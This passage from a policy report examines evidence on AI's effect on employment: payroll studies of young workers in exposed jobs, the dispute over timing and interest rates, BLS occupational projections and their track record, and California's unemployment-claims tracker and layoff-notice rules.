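The strongest evidence linking exposure to LLMs with worse job prospects comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. They divided occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three.

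For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end. In less exposed jobs, there were about 110 for every 100 at the start. Employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones (89/110 = 0.81). By the same calculation, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job displacement across the economy.

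The gap arose because employers hired fewer beginners. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often after 2022, and the decrease was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. A drop in hiring is not job displacement, because nobody loses a job, and the people it harms may never appear in claims records.

The decline was also concentrated where people use Claude to carry out tasks for them. Young people's employment fell by about 10% for each additional standard deviation of this automated use, but it showed no such link to use that helped people do the work themselves. The age pattern and the link to automated use are the best reasons to suspect that AI contributed to the decline.

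The pattern is weaker in figures for the whole country. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, which is within the margin of error. In the ADP records, it was 13.2 points over a similar period. The two estimates were close for professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points) and differed most for education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference. But ADP's records over-represent large firms and exposed occupations, and some young people may have found jobs at small firms outside the sample, so the 19% is not a reliable estimate for a whole country.

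Another analysis of national survey data supports the direction of the finding. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) rated occupations against successive stages of AI capability. In an update covering early 2023 to early 2026, they found that the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in the quarter of occupations where exposure had grown most and rose by about 3% in the quarter where it had grown least. Customer service representatives accounted for about a third of the net loss in the first group. The Stanford research institute SIEPR reports that other researchers have found similar effects, starting in 2022, on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

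### The dispute over timing

If LLMs caused the deterioration in exposed jobs, it should have begun after employers could use them. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) checked this in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, using claims records from January 2015 to October 2025. Unemployment risk is usually lower in exposed occupations than in others, often by more than half. This gap began to shrink quickly in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

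The researchers also used a statistical procedure to search for dates when the level of risk changed, without giving it ChatGPT's release date. It found a change in April 2022 for all five exposure groups. The three most exposed groups had another change between April and June 2023, but their risk then levelled off or fell.

Averages over longer periods can look more alarming. Unemployment risk in computing and mathematical jobs was 87% higher in 2023–25 than in 2022, and in office and administrative support it was 22% higher, against 5% in construction. But 2022 was an unusually good year. For office and administrative support, the 2023–25 average of 3.2% was slightly below the 3.3% of 2015–19. (The levels themselves are probably too high. The researchers multiplied one week's claimants by four to approximate a month, although most people who claim in one week also claim in the next. This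 has little effect on comparisons over time.)

Their alternative explanation is mainly about interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. In their model, a fully exposed occupation has 66% less unemployment risk than an unexposed one when the Fed's rate is zero, but only 19% less when it is 5%. If the model leaves out this link between exposure and interest rates, exposed occupations seem to do much worse after ChatGPT's release. When the link is included, the extra effect of exposure after the release is no longer statistically significant.

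Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested interest rates and found that they made almost no difference. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 17.9 percentage points before they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates and 17.8 after. Both tests are weak, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The sensitivity figures come from before 2020, when construction and other goods industries reacted most, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the figures may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The model based on claims is weak because the Fed's rate was above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT came out, so its data can hardly separate high interest rates from the spread of LLMs. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude, as their main lesson, that a study that dates AI's effect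 from November 2022 can't separate it from whatever else was happening then.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends in exposed and unexposed jobs differed before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic rise and were complete by November 2022. A correction of pandemic hiring should have stopped there, but relative employment fell another 17 points, well below its 2018–19 level, and kept falling after interest rates had peaked and begun to come down.

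Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues reply that a gap which widens gradually, with no sudden drop at ChatGPT's release, is consistent with an earlier cause. They also note that allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the 18-point gap to about 9, which could mean that the whole market for new graduates is weak. They found similar evidence in LinkedIn profiles, where people who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier graduates to start in highly exposed jobs. This shortfall began before ChatGPT's release, and these graduates were also under-represented in well-paid jobs.

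Adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect, because LLMs are good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books and courses. A slump confined to graduates also wouldn't explain why young people without degrees are affected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same split between more and less exposed jobs in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. In Dominski and Lee's figures, the fall in the most exposed occupations was about 15% for young workers without a bachelor's degree, larger than for young workers as a whole.

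AI probably did not start the deterioration in 2022. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, came out that June, but it can't explain rising claims among office and legal workers. The continued decline in the hiring of young people since then is harder to blame on interest rates, and AI is a plausible cause of part of it, though nobody has yet measured how much. The best way to measure it would be to use hiring and dismissal records to compare firms that use AI heavily with similar firms that don't, although firms that adopt AI may still differ in other ways. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues cite one such comparison, which found that firms recruiting for generative-AI roles cut junior employment relative to other firms from 2023. They also cite Danish research that found no measurable effect on earnings, even where chatbot use was nearly universal.

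### Automation that raises or lowers the skill a job needs

Even if AI is changing an occupation, the occupation's exposure score doesn't show whether wages or employment will rise or fall. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two clerical occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%.

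In a separate paper, Autor and Thompson (2026) propose an explanation based on which tasks a machine removes. If it removes the easy ones, the job demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and they earn more. If it removes the hard ones, more people can do the job and the pay falls. The economist Bouke Klein Teeselink describes a similar finding for AI, from a paper with Dan Carey, in socialscience.international's *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. The number of tasks that AI can do matters, but so does whether those tasks required the most expertise.

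An agency that treated inventory clerks and accounting clerks as equally likely to lose their jobs would have made different mistakes with each. Inventory clerks mostly needed protection against falling pay, which a programme to move them out of a fast-growing occupation would not have addressed. Training might have helped some accounting clerks qualify for the more demanding jobs that remained, but there were fewer of those jobs, so others would have needed help moving to another occupation. Before buying courses, an agency could ask local employers which tasks the software has taken over and what they now look for when they hire. The answers would help it decide whether to train clerks for the remaining jobs or help them move to other work.

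### What a ministry could get wrong

Suppose a ministry reads the 19% gap as job loss. In an invented region that started with 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs, the American rates would leave 890, against 1,100 if those jobs had kept pace. The ministry announces that AI has destroyed 210 jobs and offers retraining to the clerks who are still employed. But 100 of the 210 jobs were never created, and employers could have shed the other 110 by not replacing people who left. Few of the clerks were about to be dismissed. The people who needed help were applicants who didn't get a first job, and subsidised entry-level posts or apprenticeships might have suited them better.

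How long help should last also depends on the cause. If high interest rates have stopped firms from hiring, a clerk may need income and help with a job search until hiring recovers, and a year spent training for another occupation could be largely wasted. If AI has permanently reduced the need for beginners, the same clerk could lose that year waiting for a recovery. Help with a job search is useful in either case, so an agency can start with that while it watches whether hiring picks up as interest rates fall.

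Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues worry that blaming AI will lead governments to neglect monetary, tax and industry causes, and put students off useful subjects. In their data, graduates whose courses had covered more of the tasks LLMs can do found work somewhat faster after ChatGPT's release, and earned somewhat more if they entered highly exposed jobs. Students chose those courses, so this doesn't prove the courses helped. But it is a reason not to close a writing or programming course just because its subject has a high exposure score.

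A ministry would also be wrong to conclude from the timing that AI is harmless. The claims records end in October 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues call their result a description of the past, "not a forecast". It shows that something other than AI was hurting exposed workers in 2022, which is no reason to expect that AI won't hurt them in 2027.

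## Ten-year employment projections by occupation

Colleges and training boards have to plan years ahead, and they mostly use employment projections to do it. The American projections cover about 800 occupations in about 300 industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has calculated them in much the same way since the late 1970s, and this method limits what the projections can show about AI.

### From population to occupations

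The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* handbook describes how the Bureau first projects the size of the labour force. The Bureau takes population projections from the Census Bureau and estimates, from past trends, what share of each age, sex, race and ethnic group will be working or looking for work. It applies these shares to the population projections and adds up the results to get the future labour force. It then uses a model of the whole economy to estimate the output that this labour force would produce at full employment.

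The Bureau next divides that output among the products that final buyers, such as households and governments, will purchase. Industries have to produce more than this, because they also buy from one another. In an invented economy with a single industry, which uses up 20 cents of its own product for every dollar it makes, final sales of $100 require output of 100 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = $125. With many industries, the same calculation uses tables:

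industry output = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

Here e lists final purchases by product, B shows how much of each product an industry uses per dollar of output, and D shows which industries make each product. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

The Bureau then uses equations fitted to past data to estimate the number of jobs in each industry from its output, wages, prices and a trend that represents technological change. Finally, it divides each industry's jobs among occupations in a table called the National Employment Matrix.

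Suppose an insurance industry has 100,000 jobs, claims clerks hold 10% of them, and the Bureau projects that the industry will grow by 5% and the clerks' share will fall to 8%.

Clerks now: 100,000 × 0.10 = 10,000
Clerks in ten years: 105,000 × 0.08 = 8,400

Growth in the industry alone would have added 500 clerks. The lower share removes 2,100, so the occupation loses 1,600 jobs, or 16%.

Occupations' shares of an industry's jobs must add up to 100%, so the two percentage points that the clerks lose go to other occupations. Those occupations grow from 90,000 jobs to 96,600, or 7.3%, which is faster than the industry as a whole. Analysts review such side effects, but cutting an occupation's share cannot by itself reduce the industry's total employment.

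The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes full employment, so the size of the labour force largely determines the projected number of jobs in the whole economy. The Bureau explains that if AI raised productivity at the same rate in every industry, projected output would rise and projected employment would stay the same. AI can therefore change the mix of jobs in these projections but has little effect on the total.

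### How AI enters the calculation

AI could affect the projections by raising productivity more in some industries than in others. The Bureau says it has no data for estimating such differences, so it assumes that productivity will follow past experience. AI therefore affects the projections mainly through the occupational shares.

Analysts read research, interview experts and look for reasons an industry might need more or less of an occupation. The industry may change what it produces, outsource some work, make workers more productive, or give a task to another occupation or a machine. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a list of its reasons. In the 2024–34 edition, it reduced the share of claims adjusters because software and AI will automate much of their work, and the share of computer support specialists partly because chatbots can solve many users' problems. It raised the share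 of computer systems analysts because firms are investing in networks to support AI. The list gives the direction of each adjustment but not its size, so a reader can't tell how much of an occupation's projected decline comes from AI.

The Bureau generally adjusts a share only when the evidence is convincing. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, illustrate this with two older technologies. When digital cameras were about to replace film, the Bureau projected that employment of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014, although past data showed no decline. It made no adjustment for truck drivers because it judged that regulation and safety concerns would delay self-driving vehicles. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

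The Bureau was right to be cautious about truck drivers. It also correctly projected a decline in photographic workers, but their number fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800, almost three times the projected decline. The Bureau had good evidence that the technology would replace these workers, but it greatly underestimated how quickly this would happen.

The Bureau's judgements can also change quickly. For 2023–33, Machovec and colleagues expected strong demand for data systems to outweigh automation, and the Bureau projected 8.2% growth for database administrators. In the next edition, the Bureau reduced the occupation's share because software and other occupations were taking over database administrators' tasks.

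Forecasters can use the standard projection as a baseline and try out different assumptions about AI, rather than wait for convincing evidence. The Institute for Employment Research's *AI Skills for Life and Work* does this for Britain, exploring how AI might change the demand for labour by 2035.

### The projections for 2025–35

The Bureau projects that American employment will grow 3.5% between 2025 and 2035, from 170.3 million to 176.2 million, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade. *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) attributed a similar slowdown in the previous edition largely to an ageing population and slower population growth, so it would be a mistake to read the new one as a forecast of jobs lost to AI.

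The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that health care support will grow fastest among the major occupational groups, at 13.3%, and that office and administrative support will shrink fastest. The projected declines vary widely between kinds of office work.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | 40,400 | −34.4% |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | −25.5% |
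| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 159,600 | −15.9% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 376,100 | −5.5% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | −5.3% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 947,500 | −1.7% |

TechInformed reported that the Bureau attributes the decline in data entry only partly to AI, and also to mobile data capture and software that reads printed text. The Bureau puts both customer service representatives and web developers in its highest category of AI exposure, yet projects that web developer jobs will grow by nearly 4%.

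The regional agency with 4,000 clerical workers could use these figures to decide to fund fewer payroll courses. The figures would be less useful for deciding when to act, because the Bureau projects employment only for the final year. The 15.9% fall could come evenly over the decade or mostly in the first two years.

### How accurate the projections have been

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 reports that the Bureau correctly projected growth or decline for 86% of occupational groups, compared with 77% in its evaluation for 2012–22. But most groups grow in most decades. Eighteen of the 22 major groups grew between 2014 and 2024, so a prediction of growth for every group would have been correct for 82% of them.

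The Bureau was less accurate about how much occupations would grow. It projected average growth of 6.5%, but the actual average was 12.9%. It attributes the difference to the recoveries from the 2008–09 recession and the pandemic, which it does not try to predict.

The Bureau compares occupations' shares of total employment to judge the occupational detail separately from this error. Its benchmark is a naive projection in which every occupation keeps its starting share.

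| Test for 2014–24 | Bureau's projection | Unchanged shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of errors in shares, major groups (percentage points) | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| Sum of errors in shares, detailed occupations (percentage points) | 19.6 | 21.1 |
| Detailed occupations for which it was closer | 475 | 345 |

These sums count each misplaced job twice, once in the occupation with too many jobs and once in the one with too few. Halving them gives the share of jobs placed in the wrong detailed occupation, which was about 9.8% for the Bureau and about 10.6% for the naive projection. The Bureau's research into individual occupations therefore reduced the share of misplaced jobs by less than one percentage point. It helped more with office and administrative support, where the Bureau's error in the group's share of jobs was 1.44 percentage points, compared with 2.07 for the naive projection. Changes in how surveys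 classify occupations make the comparison less precise. Extending each occupation's recent trend would be a tougher benchmark, since predicting that the number of typists will keep falling doesn't require a large model.

Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, reviewed 50 years of changing methods and found that the Bureau had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time.

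For anyone planning around AI, the most worrying past error is the projection for secretaries. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Evaluating 1988–2000 employment projections* (2004), the Bureau projected 385,000 more secretaries (outside law and medicine) by 2000, but their number fell by 59,000. Better office technology made secretaries more productive, and managers began to do more of the routine work themselves. The Bureau's projections for that period were reasonably accurate overall, with errors below 10% for several of the largest occupations, so projections that are accurate on average can still be badly wrong about an occupation that a new technology affects.

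Europe's closest equivalent comes from Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, which projects employment by country, sector and occupation to 2035 for 32 countries. Cedefop intends its figures for comparing countries, not replacing national models. The American error rates can't be applied to these projections because the model and data are different. As with the American projections, Cedefop's totals have been less stable than its broad trends. *Skills supply and demand in Europe* (2010) confirmed the trends in earlier forecasts but lowered the estimate of job opportunities for the following decade. The inputs can also be old. The *2025 Skills forecast* took account of economic developments only up to autumn 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

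### A decade's decline in one year

A Bloomberg Tax comparison of 18 AI-exposed occupations, published on 15 May 2026, provides an early check on the American projections. Using the Bureau's annual employment and wage figures, Bloomberg Tax found that the 18 occupations together lost 0.2% of their jobs in the year to May 2025. They include medical secretaries and assistants, whose number is growing quickly along with health care. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell by 1.6%, the second annual fall in a row.

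The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in that year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) gives a projected loss of 153,700 over the decade, so about 85% of the projected decline came in roughly the first year. The two counts differ slightly because the projection includes self-employed people. The new edition starts from the lower level and projects a further fall of 5.3% by 2035, almost the same percentage as before.

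If customer service employment kept falling by 4.8% a year, it would be 39% lower after ten years. One year's fall is a poor basis for that prediction, because a weak economy or outsourcing could also have caused it. But an agency that waits for the long-run trend to change could respond several years late, so it would be sensible to check the annual figures before renewing any customer service course.

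### From a national table to a training place

States adapt the national projections to their own economies. Oregon, for example, applies the Bureau's adjustments for each occupation to its own industries (Cunningham, 2026, *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*). For 2024–34, Oregon projects 2.5% more medical transcriptionists, while the Bureau projects 4.9% fewer nationally. Office and administrative jobs are projected to fall by 1.3% in Oregon and 3.9% nationally. Local industries explain much of such differences, but the assumptions about AI are largely national, so a mistake in them will affect every state that uses them.

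State and local boards use projections to draw up lists of in-demand occupations, which help determine which courses public money can pay for. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main American law on publicly funded training, leaves the choice of occupations to these boards. They commonly set minimums for pay and yearly openings, then add or remove occupations after consulting employers.

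Selecting occupations by growth produces a very different list from selecting them by openings. Solar installers and wind turbine technicians are among the five fastest-growing occupations, but together they are projected to add fewer than 15,000 jobs nationally by 2035. Claims adjusters and related workers could easily qualify for a list based on pay and openings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' career guide *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators* gives their median pay as $78,020 and projects about 21,600 openings a year, despite a net loss of 21,800 jobs over the decade.

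Openings equal the number of people who leave an occupation plus the change in its employment. For claims adjusters, the figures imply that about 23,800 people will retire or move to other work each year, while employment falls by about 2,200. Employers could achieve the whole decline by leaving one vacancy in eleven unfilled. A board might reasonably fund a short course that leads to one of these openings, but a school-leaver choosing a 40-year career should give more weight to the decline.

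Students and careers advisers see the same projections in the Bureau's *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, whose profiles cover about four in five American jobs. The handbook's growth figures don't show whether employers want beginners. The Bureau projects that the number of software developers will grow by 15.8% between 2024 and 2034, but computing is highly exposed to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms have been hiring fewer young people in exposed jobs.

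### Manpower planning and the cobweb problem

In the 1960s, many governments used forecasts to decide how many students should study each subject, a practice known as manpower planning. Planners projected economic output, calculated how many engineers or teachers it would require, and funded that many places. Critics objected that employers do not need occupations in fixed proportions. If engineers become scarce and expensive, a firm can promote technicians or buy machines, and higher pay can draw people with engineering degrees back from management. Planners who ignored wages predicted shortages that would have shrunk without their intervention. The Bureau's matrix has a milder form of this weakness, because analysts adjust the occupational shares by judgement rather than with a model of wages.

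Students' reactions can also make a forecast wrong. Suppose employers in a region can hire 400 new technicians a year at normal pay, but only 300 graduate. Pay rises, forecasters announce a shortage, and 480 students enrol in a three-year course. When they graduate there are 80 too many, so pay falls and only 336 enrol. The next class has 451. Economists call this a cobweb, after the pattern it makes on a graph of supply and demand. Here each gap from 400 is 80% as large as the last, so the numbers gradually settle near 400. If students reacted more strongly, the swings could grow instead.

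An employment projection does little to prevent too many people from training for the same occupation, because it counts future jobs but not the people already training for them. A board could reduce this risk by publishing current enrolments beside the projected openings.

Forecasters usually say they publish projections to inform decisions, not to plan the workforce. Cedefop (2012) presented its forecasts as a guide to major trends and did not try to give precise numbers for particular jobs. The Bureau likewise suggests that readers focus on the direction and relative size of changes.

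Ten-year projections work well for a student choosing between nursing and typing, but less well for in-demand lists, because a cut-off turns a rough estimate into a yes-or-no decision. If a board funds courses only for occupations with projected growth of at least 3%, an occupation at 3.1% qualifies and one at 2.9% does not, even though the Bureau's projection of average growth for 2014–24 was wrong by 6.4 percentage points. For occupations near the cut-off, a board could pay for short courses first and commit to longer ones only if local hiring holds up.

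## Early warning from unemployment claims and layoff notices

A regional agency that wants to know whether local clerks are losing their jobs this autumn needs an early-warning indicator rather than ten-year projections. Such an indicator is a frequently updated series meant to show job loss just before or soon after it begins. Workers claim unemployment benefits soon after a layoff, and large American employers must file notices before mass layoffs. California began searching its claims for signs of AI in June 2026, and in January 2027 it will start requiring some employers to mention AI in their notices.

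### The California tracker

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026) on 21 May. It gave the Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefit in the state, 90 days to launch a dashboard of AI's effects on employment. It gave state officials 180 days to recommend changes to the law on layoff notices that would make them a better early warning. EDD must also report twice a year, until the end of 2027, on what businesses say about technology's role in their hiring decisions.

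The dashboard, called the California AI-Unemployment Tracker, went online five weeks later. EDD built it with the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Claimants choose their last occupation from a list, and the researchers give that occupation two AI exposure scores. Potential exposure is the middle score from Eloundou and colleagues. Observed exposure is the occupation's share of all Claude use, based on conversations from December 2024 and January 2025.

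The two scores can differ widely for clerical work. Data entry keyers have a potential exposure of 89% but account for only 0.02% of Claude use. Massenkoff and McCrory's newer measure, which depends on how many of an occupation's own tasks Claude covers, ranks data entry among the most exposed occupations. Hyman and colleagues repeated their main analysis with the newer measure and got the same result.

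Linking the scores to claims loses a lot of detail. EDD records occupations by broad codes from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, an old federal classification, and one code can cover more than a dozen of the occupations that have exposure scores. Hyman and colleagues average those scores, weighting each by how many Californians worked in the occupation in May 2021. The code for "computing and account-recording occupations" covers bookkeeping clerks (0.80), general office clerks (0.58), stock clerks (0.18) and even sports umpires. The average is 0.53, so the tracker counts everyone with that code as highly exposed, including stock clerks.

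The researchers then sort claims into three groups. Scores in the top quarter are high, those in the bottom quarter are low, and the rest are moderate.

| Exposure group | Potential score | Observed score (% of Claude use) | Share of 2023–25 claims, potential | Share of 2023–25 claims, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.49 or more | 0.107 or more | 30.3% | 38% |
| Moderate | 0.12 to 0.48 | 0.011 to 0.106 | 39.6% | 49% |
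| Low | Below 0.12 | Below 0.011 | 30.2% | 13% |

Like the federal exposure categories, these cut-offs are relative. Stricter cut-offs, down to the top 1%, produced sharper spikes in claims but the same overall trend.

### What the claims showed

Hyman and colleagues found no evidence that claims from highly exposed occupations were rising statewide up to May 2026. Occupations rated highly exposed on the potential measure accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–19 and 30.3% in 2023–25, but the increase was not statistically significant.

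Some groups did worse. Claims from people with a bachelor's degree who had worked in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to more than 22,000 in July 2023. By May 2026 they had fallen to about 16,000, still above their level before the pandemic. Claims from highly exposed workers also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area, and rose sharply in information and professional services, two industries with many technology firms.

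The timing makes it hard to blame AI for the first part of this rise. Claims peaked in mid-2023, when technology firms were still laying off workers they had hired during the pandemic, and the average exposure of Bay Area claimants began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues found a similar early start in national claims. Hyman and colleagues think the pandemic less convincingly explains why claims stayed high into 2026. But UCLA CCPR's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* notes that claims in the information sector have since returned to earlier levels.

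The researchers consider their comparison of the Bay Area with the rest of California some of their strongest evidence. Claims from highly exposed workers followed similar paths in both places before ChatGPT's release, then rose more in the Bay Area. For graduates, by contrast, claims from high- and low-exposure occupations were already diverging before the release. The Bay Area comparison has a different weakness, because the workers in both places are highly exposed. It shows that something affected the Bay Area more, but that could have been the end of a hiring boom in technology rather than AI.

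State officials described the results more boldly than the researchers did. *California becomes the first state to launch a tool to monitor* (2026), from the California Governor's Office, reported no statewide rise but added that the data "does demonstrate impacts to workers in high-exposure AI positions". Hyman and colleagues call the same patterns descriptive and say they can't attribute them to AI without knowing which firms had adopted it. In Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026), Hyman called the findings "an early signal, not a call for any particular policy response". The researchers' reading is better. A local office could reasonably use the graduate figures to decide which claimants to ask about AI, but not which to retrain.

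Later months have brought little change. According to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), workers in highly exposed occupations filed about 49,800 claims a month on the potential measure in the October data, down 1.3% from the month before, and about 64,500 on the observed measure, down 2.0%. A single month's raw figure can mislead. In the September update, the raw average fell by 4.4% on the potential measure, but claims rose modestly after seasonal adjustment.

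### Whether the tracker would notice a wave of layoffs

To test whether the tracker can detect AI-related layoffs, Hyman and colleagues picked six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. They took the planned dates from the employers' layoff notices and counted benefit claims from those firms' workers for the ten weeks before and after. Claims ran at around 100 a week beforehand, jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for weeks. Highly exposed workers made up a disproportionate share of the increase. After allowing for normal turnover, they estimate that about 58% of the affected employees claimed benefit within ten weeks.

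The check shows that claims respond when a large firm dismisses many people at once, which gives some reassurance about false negatives. It doesn't show that the tracker can distinguish AI layoffs from others. If a software company dismissed 300 developers because it had lost its biggest customer, the tracker would record the same spike in claims from highly exposed workers, which would be a false positive.

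Even the evidence on false negatives is only partly reassuring, because the researchers knew where to look. Suppose that AI leads Californian employers to dismiss an extra 1,000 highly exposed workers every month, spread across hundreds of firms, and that 58% of them claim. That would add 580 claims to a monthly total of about 50,000, an increase of 1.2%. The California Policy Lab described October's change of 1.3% as within the range of recent fluctuations, so the extra claims would not stand out in the statewide figures. The breakdowns by region, industry and education are more likely to reveal a loss of that size, provided that it is concentrated in particular categories.

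The tracker is also slow to show changes, even though it is monthly. It reports an average of the latest three months, which smooths out noise but delays any signal. If claims jumped from 50,000 to 56,000 a month and stayed there, the published average would be 52,000 in the first month, 54,000 in the second and 56,000 only in the third. Publication adds a further delay, as the October figures came out on 12 November. The warning comes after the people in the figures have lost their jobs, so it can only help those whose employers have yet to act.

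### People who never appear in the claims

If 58% of workers in a mass layoff claim benefit, claims data miss the other 42%. California EDD's *AI and the Labor Market* includes among non-claimants people who quickly find other work, don't know about the benefit or leave the labour force. It also lists people who don't qualify because they are self-employed, lack the necessary immigration status or have not worked long enough. Claimants also report their own occupations, which nobody verifies.

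Young workers are the most worrying gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in exposed jobs had fallen among people aged 22 to 25. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate increase in claims from younger workers, but they don't see a contradiction, because young people are less likely to claim. The tracker's charts leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because their numbers are small and erratic, though the downloadable data includes them. An official who looked only at the charts would miss the age group with the best evidence of harm.

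Many of those young people have no job to lose. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) describes a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. The size of the shortfall depends on how closely employment would have followed the old trend, but the fall of 700,000 is large either way, and it could have happened with very few unemployment claims.

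The region with 4,000 clerks could likewise lose hundreds of clerical jobs without any rise in claims if employers stopped replacing people who retire or move on. The agency could detect these losses by checking payroll records or job advertisements, or by asking employers. The twice-yearly summaries of business feedback that Newsom ordered may therefore be as useful as the dashboard, if businesses answer candidly.

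### Notice before a layoff

According to an analysis for the California Legislature's *SB 951 (Reyes)*, the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. They must give notice of a closing that affects 50 or more people within 30 days, and of a layoff that affects either 500 or more people or 50 to 499 people who make up at least a third of the site's full-time workforce. California's version, Cal-WARN, also requires 60 days' notice but applies to employers with 75 or more employees, including part-timers, and has no one-third rule.

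California law would require an insurer to give notice before dismissing 150 of the 600 full-time staff at its Sacramento office, but federal law would not, because they are only a quarter of the workforce. Neither law would require notice if the insurer dismissed 20 clerks. Employers often cut clerical jobs in small numbers across many offices, so notices are likely to miss much of the job loss that the regional agency cares about.

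Where they apply, the notices have some predictive value. Krolikowski and Lunsford (2024), in *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, collected notices from the states going back to 1990 and found that the number of workers covered by notices in a state helped to predict its new unemployment claims, unemployment rate and private employment. The notices were most predictive one and two months ahead, as expected from a law that requires 60 days' notice. A national index built from the state figures substantially improved forecasts of changes in manufacturing employment. These findings don't show that notices can predict losses in office work, where firms more often shrink without a closure or a mass layoff.

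Two months' notice is too short for a nine-month course but long enough to help people look for work while they are still being paid. According to California EDD's *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026), employers have had to state in each notice since January 2026 whether they will arrange services for the affected workers, such as an orientation session, through the local workforce board or another body. Employers may decline to arrange any, but those that agree must coordinate the services within 30 days of the notice. With 60 days' notice, that leaves at least 30 days before anyone's job ends.

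The best evidence that warning time helps workers comes from Sweden, where many workers become entitled to longer notice at age 55. *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2025) compares people just above and just below that age. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so differences in how they fare after a layoff are probably due to the notice. Workers with longer notice spent less time out of work and earned higher wages in their next jobs, most likely because they could search while still employed.

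The Swedish result is better evidence than the American survey of displaced workers, which found no benefit from written notice but compared workers from different firms, often long after the layoff. However, the Swedish result concerns workers in their mid-fifties whose notice became longer, and a 25-year-old Californian with 60 days' notice might gain less. People who know they are leaving also have less reason to work hard. Some Swedish employers avoided this problem by agreeing on severance pay with the worker instead of the extra notice.

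### Asking employers whether AI is to blame

Claims records don't contain the employer's reason for a layoff, so some states have decided to ask for it. In March 2025, New York began asking on its layoff notice form whether technological innovation or automation had contributed. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that more than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices since then and that none had answered yes.

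Employers are much more willing to mention AI in public. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. It attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI in 2025, or 4.5% of the 1.2 million announced that year. A company may later cut more or fewer jobs than it announced.

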